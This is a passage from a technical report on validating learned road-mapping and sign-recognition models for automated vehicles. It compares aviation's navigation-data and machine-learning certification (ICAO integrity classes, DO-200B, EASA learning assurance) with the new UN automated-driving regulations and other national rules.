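| Original division | 64.8 | 63.8 |
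| Separate areas | 39.8 | 60.4 |
| Separate cities or districts | 23.6 | 44.8 |

The last nuScenes figure may even overstate accuracy, because the training data came from Boston and one district of Singapore, and the test data came from two other districts of Singapore.

Accuracy falls further when the cameras also change. In *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a model trained on nuScenes scored 48.8 on that dataset, 14.8 on Argoverse 2, and 13.0 on a campus with different sensors and roads. After training that included campus data, it scored 56.9 on the campus. Local data can therefore recover much of the lost accuracy, although part of the gain could again come from the model memorizing the place.

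*GenMapping* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains that a network that learns to judge distance from one set of cameras also learns their focal length and position, so it puts the lines in the wrong place when used with other cameras. Li and colleagues reduced the problem by projecting the images onto an assumed flat road before the network processes them. This keeps the camera's geometry out of the learned part but distorts anything that isn't flat.

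MapLightning does not use recorded camera positions, so errors in them cannot affect its accuracy. Zheng and colleagues report no loss when those positions are wrong, while the accuracy score of a model with an overhead grid fell from 26.7 to 7.5 in the worst case. Their test left the images unchanged. If a kerb knocks a camera out of line, the images change too, and MapLightning was trained on images from the old position. An assessor would need a test in which the camera itself has moved.

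### Aerial images, signs and changed roads

Kim and colleagues' work also suggests how much a network can extract from overhead images alone. They replaced all six camera images with black ones, leaving only the satellite image. A version of ReSMap that processes each moment separately still scored 40.1, down from 47.3. MapTracker, a strong camera-only model from 2024, scores about the same with all its cameras working.

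The satellite image has to be current and correctly aligned. Lengerer and colleagues deliberately shifted their aerial images and found that the score stayed steady for shifts of up to 0.2 metres, then declined gradually. Neither they nor Kim and colleagues could do much about outdated images, which show the old lanes if a crew repaints them after the flight. Kim and colleagues also leave open how well their model works around tunnels, dense trees and tall buildings, because public driving data lacks such scenes with good satellite images.

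The most useful figure for signs is still Baidu's from 2018, when automatic recognition was right 95.4% of the time. Current models very probably do better, but a useful test would count complete attributes, each with the right lane, direction and starting point, and include those the software missed.

Fleet cars can also detect changes by comparing their sensor data with the stored map. But nearly all signs are unchanged on any given day, so even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a fleet checks a million mapped signs once a week and 1% of signs change each year. About 190 will have changed since the last check. If the software detects 95% of the changes and wrongly reports 1% of the unchanged signs, it raises about 180 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones. Waiting until several cars report the same change removes many false alarms, but not those caused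 by a tree that hides the sign from every car. It also delays the correct alarms, and Wijaya and colleagues count roadworks and lane closures among the things that can change within hours.

Leakage is particularly harmful in change detection. A network that has memorized a street may draw the old lane dividers after a crew has moved them, and comparing its output with the equally old map would then show no difference. A test of change detection should therefore include streets from the training data that have since changed, because streets where the map is still right cannot reveal this failure.

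### Checks without reference data

Some errors can be detected from the map alone. *Geo-Data-Driven HD Map Generation Workflow with Integrated Reference-Free Constraint-Based Verification* (He, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes lane maps generated from public road and elevation data for four German cities. A program tested every lane against rules written in formal logic. A language model can help draft new rules, but it takes no part in the checking. Conventional software, not a trained network, drew the lanes, but the same checks would work on a learned map.

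In 45 maps, the program checked that every boundary point had a height, that no lane led back into itself, and that each boundary had at least two distinct points. In 13 maps, it checked that no lane turned more tightly than a radius of 10 metres, the minimum in a German guideline for urban roads. It found no violations. The researchers then deliberately damaged a map of Braunschweig by removing ten heights, making ten lanes too narrow and making ten lanes lead back into themselves. The program found all 30 defects and raised no false alarms.

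That result shows that the program works, but it is weak evidence of how many real map errors the program would find, because each planted defect broke a rule written for that kind of defect. He and colleagues warn that passing the rules does not prove a map correct. The rules also ran on a converted copy of the map, so the conversion could have hidden an error or added one.

| Error in the map | Would such rules catch it? |
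|---|---|
| A boundary point has no height | Yes |
| A lane is only one metre wide | Yes |
| A lane leads into itself | Yes |
| A motorway lane has a limit of 30 km/h between two stretches at 120 | Yes, with a rule about sudden changes, but roadworks could make it true |
| A whole street lies three metres too far east | No, if its connections still fit |
| A stop sign is missing | No, unless another entry implies that it should exist |
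| The limit is 70 km/h instead of 50 along the whole road | No |
| The map shows the junction as it was before rebuilding | No |

A false map can pass every rule-based check if it is consistent, and learned models are good at producing plausible roads. If a network reproduces a junction as it was before rebuilding, the lanes have normal widths and connect properly because the junction once existed. Rules are still useful because they are easy to run, cover every lane instead of a sample, and show exactly where an error is. They can also reduce the number of simple mistakes that editors have to handle. But only a comparison with the road, or with a recent and independent record of it, can show that the rest of the map is correct.

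### From an error rate to a national map

An error rate that sounds small can leave a great many errors in a whole country. Suppose a national map covers 400,000 kilometres of road with five signs or speed limits per kilometre, or two million attributes in total. Suppose also that:

- software reads each attribute with Baidu's error rate of 4.6%
- editors correct 19 out of 20 of its errors and add none of their own
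- 1% of the attributes change on the road each year
- the data is six months old on average.

| Source of error | Share of attributes | Wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic reading, before correction | 4.6% | 92,000 |
| Automatic reading, after correction | 0.23% | 4,600 |
| Changes since the survey | 0.5% | 10,000 |
| Total after correction | 0.73% | 14,600 |

These inputs are illustrative except for Baidu's rate, which is eight years old. Even so, once editors have corrected the map, its age causes more than twice as many errors as the software. Halving the software's error rate would remove 2,300 wrong attributes, while cutting the map's average age to one month would remove about 8,300.

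If errors and driving were spread evenly, a car that drives 15,000 kilometres in a year would pass about 550 wrong attributes. Most would be harmless, and only some would concern reliable map attributes. But if one in ten could affect safety, the map would contain 1,460 such errors.

The 3,000 error-free checks support a limit of one wrong attribute in 1,000, which would still allow 2,000 errors across the country. To show that there are no more than 20 errors, an assessor would have to check about 280,000 attributes, or one in seven, and find every one correct. At five minutes each, this would take more than 23,000 hours, and some of the signs would change during that time.

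## How aviation certifies navigation data and learned components

Aviation authorities have long approved the companies that process navigation data, and aircraft rely on that data to find runways in cloud. This approval process is a concrete example of what stringent certification of road map data would involve. Aviation is a less useful model for learned components because its guidance on them, though detailed, is mostly provisional.

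### From the surveyor to the cockpit

When an airport moves a runway threshold, the start of the part available for landing, a surveyor measures the new position and the country's aeronautical information service publishes it. A data company adds it to a worldwide database. A second company, often the avionics maker, converts the database for a particular flight computer, and the airline loads it into its aircraft. Countries put planned changes into effect on the same dates, 28 days apart, and publish them in advance so that everyone in the chain has time to process them. Pilots receive urgent changes as separate notices.

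The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sorts these data into integrity classes. The class depends on how likely it is that using a corrupted value would put a flight at severe risk:

| Class | Likelihood of severe risk | Example | Highest error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Very low | Boundary of an airspace region | 1 in 1,000 |
| Essential | Low | Position of a radio beacon on an air route | 1 in 100,000 |
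| Critical | High | Position of a runway threshold | 1 in 100 million |

The probabilities come from earlier editions of ICAO's Annex 15. The current definitions describe only the risk, but people in the industry still quote the numbers.

The standard for the companies' processing is called DO-200B in the United States and ED-76A in Europe. A supplier and its customer first agree on requirements for accuracy, resolution, traceability, timeliness, completeness and format. They also choose one of three assurance levels. Level 1 is for critical data, Level 2 for essential data and Level 3 for routine data, and stricter levels require more checking. The supplier must qualify any software tool whose output nobody checks.

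Checksums provide much of the protection for navigation data. A 32-bit checksum misses only about one in 4.3 billion random changes. It cannot detect mistakes made before it was calculated, so suppliers also have to compare their data with the source.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies data suppliers in the EU, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues them letters of acceptance in the United States. Both agencies distinguish companies that produce a general database from companies that adapt one to particular avionics. The agencies assess a supplier's procedures rather than checking every entry.

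### One million speed limits

In its guidance on machine learning, EASA describes integrity as the assurance that storage, processing or transmission has not corrupted the data. The ICAO figures limit this kind of error but do not guarantee that the data match the world. If the surveyor measures the wrong line on the runway, every aircraft will receive the wrong threshold even if the data are never corrupted. Aviation has separate accuracy requirements for the measurement itself, such as 1 metre for a threshold.

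A road map with one million speed-limit entries shows how far apart the classes are. The audit samples follow the 3/p rule for 95% confidence and assume that errors are independent:

| Class | Expected wrong entries at the limit | Error-free audit sample |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Essential | 10 | 300,000 |
| Critical | 0.01, or one in 100 such maps | 300 million |

These samples support a claim about the process that produced the map. For a claim about a single map, the essential class needs somewhat fewer checks, about 259,000, because the sample then covers a quarter of all entries. No audit of a single map can show that it meets the critical class. Even if an auditor checked all one million entries and found no error, the result would support a limit of only about three in a million, 300 times too weak.

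Aviation therefore uses checksums and controlled procedures, rather than samples, to justify confidence in critical-class data. A computer can also compare every processed entry with its source record. Checking entries against the road costs much more because a person or vehicle has to go there.

This difference matters for maps made by learned models. In aviation, an authority publishes the value and data companies must preserve it, but a model that reads speed limits from images is itself the source. At the 4.6% error rate that Baidu reported for sign recognition in 2018, it would produce 46,000 wrong entries per million, and a processing chain that met the critical class would deliver practically all of them unchanged. A road version of DO-200B would also have to set an accuracy requirement for the model or for the people who correct its output.

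### Learning assurance, step by step

Aircraft software has a development assurance level (DAL) from A to E. DAL A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic and DAL D is for those whose failure would have minor effects, so the letters run in the opposite direction to the ASIL. The usual methods have the same problems with neural networks as ISO 26262. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer list traceability and structural coverage among these problems.

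EASA's answer is learning assurance, which it set out in a 2024 concept paper. It aims to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model copes with new and disturbed inputs. Engineers draw the process as a W, because a second V for data and training sits inside the usual V of requirements and tests. For a network that finds runways in camera images, the steps would be roughly as follows:

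1. The developer plans the process and explains how it will show compliance with each objective.
2. It sets requirements for the model and the software that handles its inputs and outputs. It also defines the ODD with parameters such as brightness and blur from vibration. Data requirements start from the list in ED-76A and add the quality of the labels and how well the data represent real flights.
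3. It collects and labels images, then divides them into a training set, a validation set for comparing candidate models, and an independent test set. To check completeness, it can count the images for each combination of conditions.
4. Before training, it chooses the type of model, the metrics and their acceptable levels. It must also give a bound on how much worse the model could perform on new data.
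5. It trains the model, keeps records and shows that the training is reproducible.
6. It measures performance on the test set and examines the effects of sensor noise, bad weather, unfamiliar images and images designed to mislead the network. If it changes the data or the training after a poor result, it may need a new test set.
7. It converts the frozen model for the aircraft's computer and checks whether the conversion has changed the model's behaviour. Integration and tests of the whole system follow.

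Much of this resembles ISO/PAS 8800, and developers face some of the same difficulties. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) proposes a method for defining the operational domain because EASA gives developers no further guidance on it. EASA also acknowledges that nobody can list all the possible backgrounds in a set of images.

The bound in step 4 is the most ambitious requirement. EASA gives a formula from statistical learning theory for the gap between a model's error in training and its error in use:

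gap < √((d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a type of model can fit. With a million examples, a δ of 5% and a d of 1,000, the gap is below 8.7 percentage points. A detector with a 1% error in training could be wrong almost 10% of the time in use. With a d of one million, which a large network can exceed, the bound is 83 points and therefore useless. Reducing it to one point would take about 124 billion examples.

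EASA recognises that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks. It suggests instead using bounds that are based on a large test set and do not depend on the model's complexity. This is workable, but the limits of statistical testing apply again.

EASA's concept paper compensates for these weaknesses by restricting developers. EASA will initially accept supervised learning only where no part of the learned component needs DAL A or B. It does not accept models that continue to learn in service. It also bars developers from lowering the assurance level of items inside a learned component, whereas ISO 26262 lets a carmaker split an ASIL D requirement so that the network needs only QM.

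### Two sets of rules, both unfinished

The concept paper is not law, but EASA can apply it to individual projects through special conditions and written agreements. EASA is still developing the binding rules. It published its first proposal, which responds to the EU's AI Act, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is meant to apply the general rules to individual fields of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026.

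In June 2026 EASA also published a draft of the next concept paper. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and systems that act with little or no human involvement.

Industry and authorities are writing a common standard in parallel, which SAE calls ARP6983 and its European counterpart EUROCAE calls ED-324. Their joint committee has existed since 2019. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the first issue covers only supervised models that do not change in service, up to DAL C. A 2025 ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Worked examples and supporting information are due in June 2027.

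Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and the avionics company Collins Aerospace, report that EASA fears the standard will arrive too late to support its rules, while the FAA objects that the standard concentrates on the development process instead of the finished model. The FAA wants developers to set requirements for properties such as expected error, confidence and sensitivity to small changes in the input, and then show that the deployed system meets them.

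The FAA's objection seems justified. As the stop sign example showed, a team can complete every stage of a process and still choose a metric that hides dangerous misses. But measurements of the finished model cannot replace process evidence at the strictest levels, where a convincing test would take far too long. The committee has not agreed on guidance for DAL A or B, which suggests it has not found enough evidence of either kind.

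### A camera that looks for runways

Many proposed uses of learned models in aviation are perception tasks. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists detecting other aircraft, runways, debris on runways, and obstacles where a drone is about to deliver a package.

Visual landing guidance is the best-known case. The Swiss company Daedalean developed a system that uses a neural network to find the runway in camera images and help the pilot with the approach. Daedalean and EASA studied the system in a joint project, and EASA credits their report with developing the W-shaped process. AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* describes a second project, on detecting other aircraft. The report on it, EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II*, covers out-of-distribution detection, the network's assurance level and how the network is combined with conventional tracking software.

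These projects examined how to assure such systems but did not approve them for flight. EASA's 2024 concept paper describes its guidance as only partially applied in its use cases, including visual landing guidance. Daedalean applied for approval of traffic detection in 2021, and by April 2022 the FAA and EASA had each opened the formal procedure for settling how to show compliance. The company planned to have both systems certified at DAL C in 2023. It planned an upgrade to DAL B for 2024 so that the system could land an aircraft in an emergency, but EASA's concept paper excluded DAL B.

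There seems to be no public record that either system has been approved for flight. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first EASA applications within 12 months, beginning with runway-overrun warnings. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 overview lists guidance, research and proposed rules, but no approved product.

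In Bezzecchi and colleagues' account, the learned function that has advanced furthest is a small neural network, built by Collins, that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It replaces a calculation that needs more computing power, and Collins chose it partly because the risk was low. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its ODD, the training data and process, and test results. The two then agreed on a method for showing compliance at DAL D, the lowest level with any safety effect. The agreement is an achievement, but it offers little guidance on certifying a perception network, such as one that has to find a runway in fog. The altitude network has a few numerical inputs that engineers can define, and the pilot can ignore its recommendation.

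### Road practice compared with aviation

Borg and colleagues recommended transferring knowledge from aerospace to the car industry. The comparison shows which parts are missing on the road:

| Subject | Aviation | Roads at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Classes of data | ICAO assigns a class to each kind of data | Each developer decides which attributes must be reliable |
| Accuracy | ICAO sets values for each kind of data | 10 to 20 centimetres is an industry convention for HD maps |
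| Processing | DO-200B/ED-76A has three assurance levels | ISO 19157 names categories of quality but sets no minimum |
| Suppliers | Authorities approve them | European and American authorities do not approve map makers for safety |
| Source of a value | A responsible authority publishes it | The map maker often extracts it from images |
| Planned changes | Common dates and advance notice | No common dates, and notice varies |
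| Strictest level for learned models | DAL C for now | ISO/PAS 8800 has no comparable ceiling |
| Performance on new data | The developer must give a bound | The developer chooses the metrics and thresholds |

The first six rows describe a working system for data, while the last two depend on provisional guidance. Aviation is stricter about learned perception mainly because it has not yet allowed the difficult uses. Many road vehicles already use learned perception models, and the specification for road vehicles appeared in 2024, before aviation's.

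### Why the transfer is disputed

An obvious objection is that roads change quickly. Suppose 1% of the million speed limits change each year and the map maker learns of each change only at the next update. With a 28-day cycle, about 380 entries would be out of date on average. The essential class allows only 10 wrong entries and the critical class practically none, so stricter processing would achieve very little.

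Advance notice would help more than faster updates. If road authorities published planned changes with a starting date, as aviation authorities do, the map could already contain the new limit when it took effect. Temporary roadworks and emergencies would still need a faster channel, like aviation's urgent notices to pilots. The objection therefore applies less to aviation's methods than to using them without comparable notices from road authorities.

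A second objection is that no authority accredits map suppliers, but legislators could change that. The practical difficulty is that thousands of towns and road agencies decide where signs go, and many may not keep complete digital records. Approving a map maker's procedures would not necessarily solve this problem, but it would still be useful because each carmaker now has to judge its supplier separately. The certificate should state how the supplier checks its data against the road.

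A large fleet seems to need stricter data than aviation does. If ten million cars each use 100 speed-limit entries a day, that makes a billion uses. With errors spread evenly and at the limit for the essential class, about 10,000 of these uses would involve a wrong value every day. At the limit for the critical class, about ten would. But a large fleet also passes most signs often enough to reveal many errors quickly, provided that the cars' own detectors do not make the same mistake. Cost matters too, because a road map has to cover far more objects than an aviation database, and car buyers are more sensitive to price than airlines are.

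Finally, a car can usually stop, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. This is a good reason to accept a lower class for data that the car can check on the road. If the map shows a lane where the sensors detect a barrier, the car can slow down and ignore the map. The reason doesn't apply when nothing alerts the car to the error. If the map gives a limit of 100 km/h on a road where the limit is 50 and no sign is visible, the car has no reason to stop. The same is true at the end of a cleared motorway stretch. Even if the car detects the problem, stopping in a motorway lane may be unsafe.

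Pilots can also compare the database with charts, instruments and instructions from controllers, while the occupants of a car above Level 2 may not be watching. It would therefore make sense to classify road data by how much harm an error could cause and whether the vehicle could detect it in time. A speed limit repeated on frequent signs might then count as routine, and the end of a cleared stretch as critical.

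## What authorities and independent assessors check

Aviation authorities approve the companies that process navigation data, while vehicle authorities approve vehicles and some of their parts. Vehicle authorities check perception and maps mainly for their effect on how the vehicle drives. The newest rules date from 24 June 2026, when WP.29, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations, adopted two closely matching texts on automated driving systems. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group explained that the texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and later monitoring than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria (session reports in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, 2026, on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation).

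### Two texts with different legal force

UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 both cover driving automation at Level 3 and above. The UN regulation belongs to a 1958 agreement, whose members mostly use type approval. The GTR belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's overview, explains that a UN regulation binds the countries that apply it, while a GTR is a template that each country can choose to turn into law.

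Countries also recognise each other's approvals only under the 1958 agreement. A manufacturer that obtains approval in one member country can sell the vehicle in the others without further checks. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that more than half of the 62 parties to that agreement voted on the regulation, all in favour. Thirteen countries voted for the GTR.

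Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) formally notified the parties on 30 July 2026, giving them six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties, meaning at least 13, object. The June vote established the GTR, but the GTR has no effect on vehicles until countries act on it. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026), a country that decides it cannot adopt a GTR has to tell WP.29 why.

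### What the manufacturer has to show

The manufacturer first needs a safety management system that covers development, production and use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm's analysis, lists regular internal and external audits among the system's elements. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the authority or its technical service checks that the company's safety policy covers five subjects: its principles, the risks of its work, who is responsible for safety, evidence of commitment, and how the company involves its staff. This policy check does not measure how reliably the vehicle detects objects such as stop signs.

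The safety case has to connect the company's procedures to the vehicle. The manufacturer must describe the operational design domain (ODD) in some detail, including geographic limits, road types, weather and lighting. Under Regulation No. 185, the approval authority reviews the case, whereas the global technical regulation (GTR) lets each country designate its own assessor.

The evidence comes from three kinds of test, which have different strengths for a perception component:

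| Test | Possible use for stop signs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Thousands of junctions with hidden or damaged signs | Simulated images may affect the network differently from real ones |
| Test track | Repeated trials of the real camera with the same sign | Few signs and little variety in the background |
| Public roads | Real dirt, light and surroundings | Rare conditions may not occur during the test |

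The manufacturer has to show that its simulator is credible, and authorities can demand demonstrations or extra tests. They also run their own checks, called confirmatory tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, guidance that the European Commission proposed in April 2026 says an assessor may consider the system's description and the claims in the safety case, among other things, when choosing scenarios. The scenarios may lie inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. An assessor could therefore take a car onto a road that only looks like a motorway, as in Abbaspour and colleagues' example, and see whether the car offers automated driving there.

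Confirmatory tests are spot checks. If a car stops correctly at all 60 signs on a test route, the 3/p rule shows only that its miss rate is probably below 5%. Evidence for a stricter limit has to come from the manufacturer's own data. The assessor's more important job is to find out how the manufacturer collected those data and what is missing from them.

The Commission proposed judging coverage by the operating environment, the skills the vehicle needs, the types of scenario and the traffic rules, and warned that none of these is enough on its own. In another proposal, it encourages manufacturers to explain statistically why they chose a given number of people for user tests. An assessor could request a similar calculation for the number of stop signs tested.

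### Reporting after approval

The fourth element is in-service monitoring and reporting. Manufacturers must report critical and significant occurrences (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026), and vehicles must record safety-relevant data.

The Commission's researchers have also tested two indicators that could warn of trouble before a crash, using recordings of everyday driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both indicators depend on another road user being close, so neither would flag a car that ignores a stop sign at an empty junction. The manufacturer would have to look for such misses separately, for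 example by comparing recorded stops with the map.

### Perception and maps in the UN texts

The GTR treats perception mostly as part of driving behaviour. The system "shall detect and respond to objects and events relevant to" the driving task, must obey traffic law, and must not cause collisions. Sidley notes that the GTR sets no quantitative performance requirements and prescribes no technology. It therefore sets no minimum detection rate for stop signs or maximum error rate for maps, and manufacturers need not use an HD map.

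The list of things to detect is still under discussion. In May 2026, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". Other experts replied that an annex already describes animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The group postponed the question. Such definitions matter because a perception team has to turn them into object classes, labels and test cases.

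A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* would clarify in guidance that a manufacturer's description of its automated system may include map data, sensors and satellite positioning that the system shares with other functions. The manufacturer may also include information from outside the vehicle if needed to meet the requirements.

This would at least show the assessor where a map matters. For a cleared motorway stretch, the safety case should explain how often the map could be wrong or out of date about where the stretch ends. An assessor can ask for the reference data and the date of the last survey, but the GTR gives no figure to compare them with.

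The guidance document will not set a binding figure either. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to state that the document adds no requirements and that authorities should assess each safety case on its own merits. WP.29 received a version dated 13 November 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists March 2027 as the document's possible adoption date, about two months after Regulation No. 185 should take effect.

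### How authorities plan to assess AI

Britain and Germany proposed a UN working group on AI in early 2025, arguing that approval authorities and technical services lacked a frame of reference for auditing how AI systems are developed. WP.29 set up the group, but progress has been slow. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025), WP.29 changed the group's one-year plan in March 2026, and Sweden pointed out that someone would eventually have to clarify how authorities should assess AI.

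The group's first consolidated draft, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers perception, planning and systems that combine them. It sorts the risks into six groups:

- the whole system, such as poor documentation
- the specification, such as a badly defined purpose
- the model and its training, such as a lack of robustness
- data management, such as data that no longer resemble the road
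- verification and validation, such as gaps in the tests
- operation, such as failures that nobody detects.

The draft gives examples of how companies can manage each risk. These could become a useful checklist for an authority with little experience of machine learning. But the draft is a reference document, so a manufacturer would not fail approval simply for ignoring one of the examples.

In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed adding an AI management system to the existing ones for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. Authorities would examine how a company handles data, develops and verifies models, and controls changes. The Netherlands presented it as an advantage that authorities would need no special test procedures for AI products. That would save a great deal of work, but the FAA's objection to the draft aviation standard, that a well-run process can still produce a poor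 model, could also be raised here. The audit would be more convincing if the authority also tested a sample of the company's models on data the company had never seen.

Japan is concerned about end-to-end systems, in which a single model performs the whole driving task. These systems depend less on HD maps, which makes them cheaper to introduce in new places, but they also give an assessor less to examine. When a system has separate components, an assessor can check its object database to see whether the car detected a stop sign. An end-to-end model may have no such database, so the assessor sees only that the car stopped, possibly only because the vehicle in front stopped.

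End-to-end models create a practical problem for approval. Under SAE's proposed guidance, a manufacturer whose system is involved in a collision during testing must analyse the root cause and, if the system contributed, show how it has dealt with that cause. With an end-to-end model, the manufacturer may be unable to tell whether the cause was perception or planning. Japan wants to explore explainability for this reason, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that amendments to Regulation No. 185 are among the possible results. Any amendments are some way off, since GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2029 as the deadline for the final drafts of the next phase.

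### As safe as which driver?

Regulation No. 185 and the GTR require a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The draft guidance lets manufacturers choose how to make this comparison, without presuming that one method is better than another. A manufacturer could compare crash rates, or model how an attentive driver would react in a particular situation.

Any manufacturer that uses crash statistics as a benchmark has to decide which drivers to leave out, and the choice can change the result considerably. Suppose, using invented shares, that drunk, tired and reckless drivers cause half of all road deaths but cover only 10% of the distance. The remaining drivers cause the other half over 90% of the distance, so their death rate is 0.5/0.9, or 56% of the average. This lowers the American benchmark from 1.10 to 0.61 deaths per 100 million miles. The distance a vehicle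 must drive without a death to show that it meets the benchmark then rises from 272 million to about 490 million miles.

Neither benchmark applies directly to a stop sign detector. A careful driver occasionally misses a sign too, usually because something hides it, but may still slow down because the junction looks dangerous. A fair comparison would have to include the chance that the driver or the car slows down despite missing the sign.

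### Whether fixed tests would be better

The main argument for the flexible approach is that nobody can write one test for every automated vehicle. A shuttle on a private campus and a lorry on a motorway need different skills, and a test written for today's sensors may not suit later ones. Siddartha Khastgir, quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), welcomed the rules for being neutral about technology and use. OICA, the international association of carmakers, praised them for bridging different certification systems. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators told NHTSA that it too supports performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones (AAMVA, 2026).

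Fixed tests can also be misleading. If a manufacturer knows the 20 junctions in an official test, its engineers can collect training images there. The detector may then pass because it was trained on those junctions, just as mapping networks scored so well on streets in their training data.

Supporters of fixed criteria can cite the older UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping at Level 3. It requires a forward detection range of at least 46 metres for systems that drive at up to 60 km/h. A car at that speed that reacts after half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared stops in about 43 metres, which is within the required range. A technical service can measure the range on a track and compare results across manufacturers. The test shows little about how a system handles faded signs or pedestrians in unusual clothes, but a system that fails it is clearly unfit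 for that speed.

The flexible approach also depends heavily on the assessor. In September 2026, Britain listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provisions, and assessment provisions that have no matching requirement. Two authorities could read the same safety case and reasonably reach different decisions. Mutual recognition makes this more serious, because other countries normally have to accept the more lenient authority's approval. Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements also apply to authorities that receive approvals. Britain answered that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

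A safety case seems the right instrument for a whole vehicle, since no list of tests could cover everything it might meet. But this is a weak reason for setting no numerical requirements at all. Regulators could set minimum performance for a few narrow tasks, such as detecting undamaged stop signs in clear weather, without prescribing how the vehicle achieves it. A manufacturer would still need the safety case for everything else. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (FIA, 2026) describes the rules as a beginning, expected to evolve with experience on the road. Later revisions might be a good time to add such minimums.

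### Other rules around the world

The UN texts join several existing and planned regimes:

| Rule | What it covers | Who decides before sale | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Level 3 and above | Approval authority | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles | Approval authority | In force |
| UN Regulation No. 171 | Driver assistance | Approval authority | In force |
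| US federal standards | Vehicles in general | Manufacturer | No federal standard for ADS |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | Levels 3 and 4 | Mandatory national standard | Applies to new types from July 2027 and all types from July 2028 |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Self-driving vehicles | Government | Full system planned for the second half of 2027 |

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) combines tests with an audit of the manufacturer's documents and safety management. It also gives an indicative limit of 10^-7 deaths per hour of operation, which is stricter than the American death rate of about 2.75 × 10^-7 per hour at an average of 25 mph. To demonstrate the EU figure from driving data alone, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death. At that speed, this is roughly 750 million miles, almost three times what Waymo's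 driverless cars have covered, so in practice manufacturers have to rely on other evidence.

UN Regulation No. 171, which covers systems that leave the driver responsible, allows for cars that cannot follow every national traffic rule during some manoeuvres, because the driver's continued involvement should compensate. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, drivers may supervise a system less as it gets better. Driver supervision is therefore likely to be the weakest safeguard for a detector that very rarely misses signs.

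US law requires federal standards to be specific and objective. A safety case is neither, and Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not adopt the GTR as regulation. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance. It opened a year-long consultation on 31 July 2026, and possible chapters of the guidance include safety cases, work zones and testing methods. NHTSA announced that it has also studied how 81 existing standards could apply to automated vehicles. Many of those standards assume a person behind a steering wheel, so the work removes obstacles to unusual designs more than it tests perception. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand the agency's powers over automated vehicles.

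China told the UN working party that its national rules build on the GTR but contain additional and more detailed provisions. GlobalAutoRegs reports that, under the published standard, a Level 3 vehicle whose driver does not take over must be able to change lanes and should try to stop at the roadside. It may stop in its own lane only if a severe failure makes a roadside stop unsafe. A car that changes lanes with a failing camera therefore needs another way to detect whether the lane is free.

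Britain's Act requires safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The wording is close to the UN benchmark and, like it, does not specify which comparison to use.

An AI safety component in a vehicle can count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, but the Act's detailed requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight do not apply directly to vehicles under type approval. The Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The Act will therefore affect a stop sign detector mostly through later changes to vehicle law.

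### A speed limit that must be right for 90% of the distance

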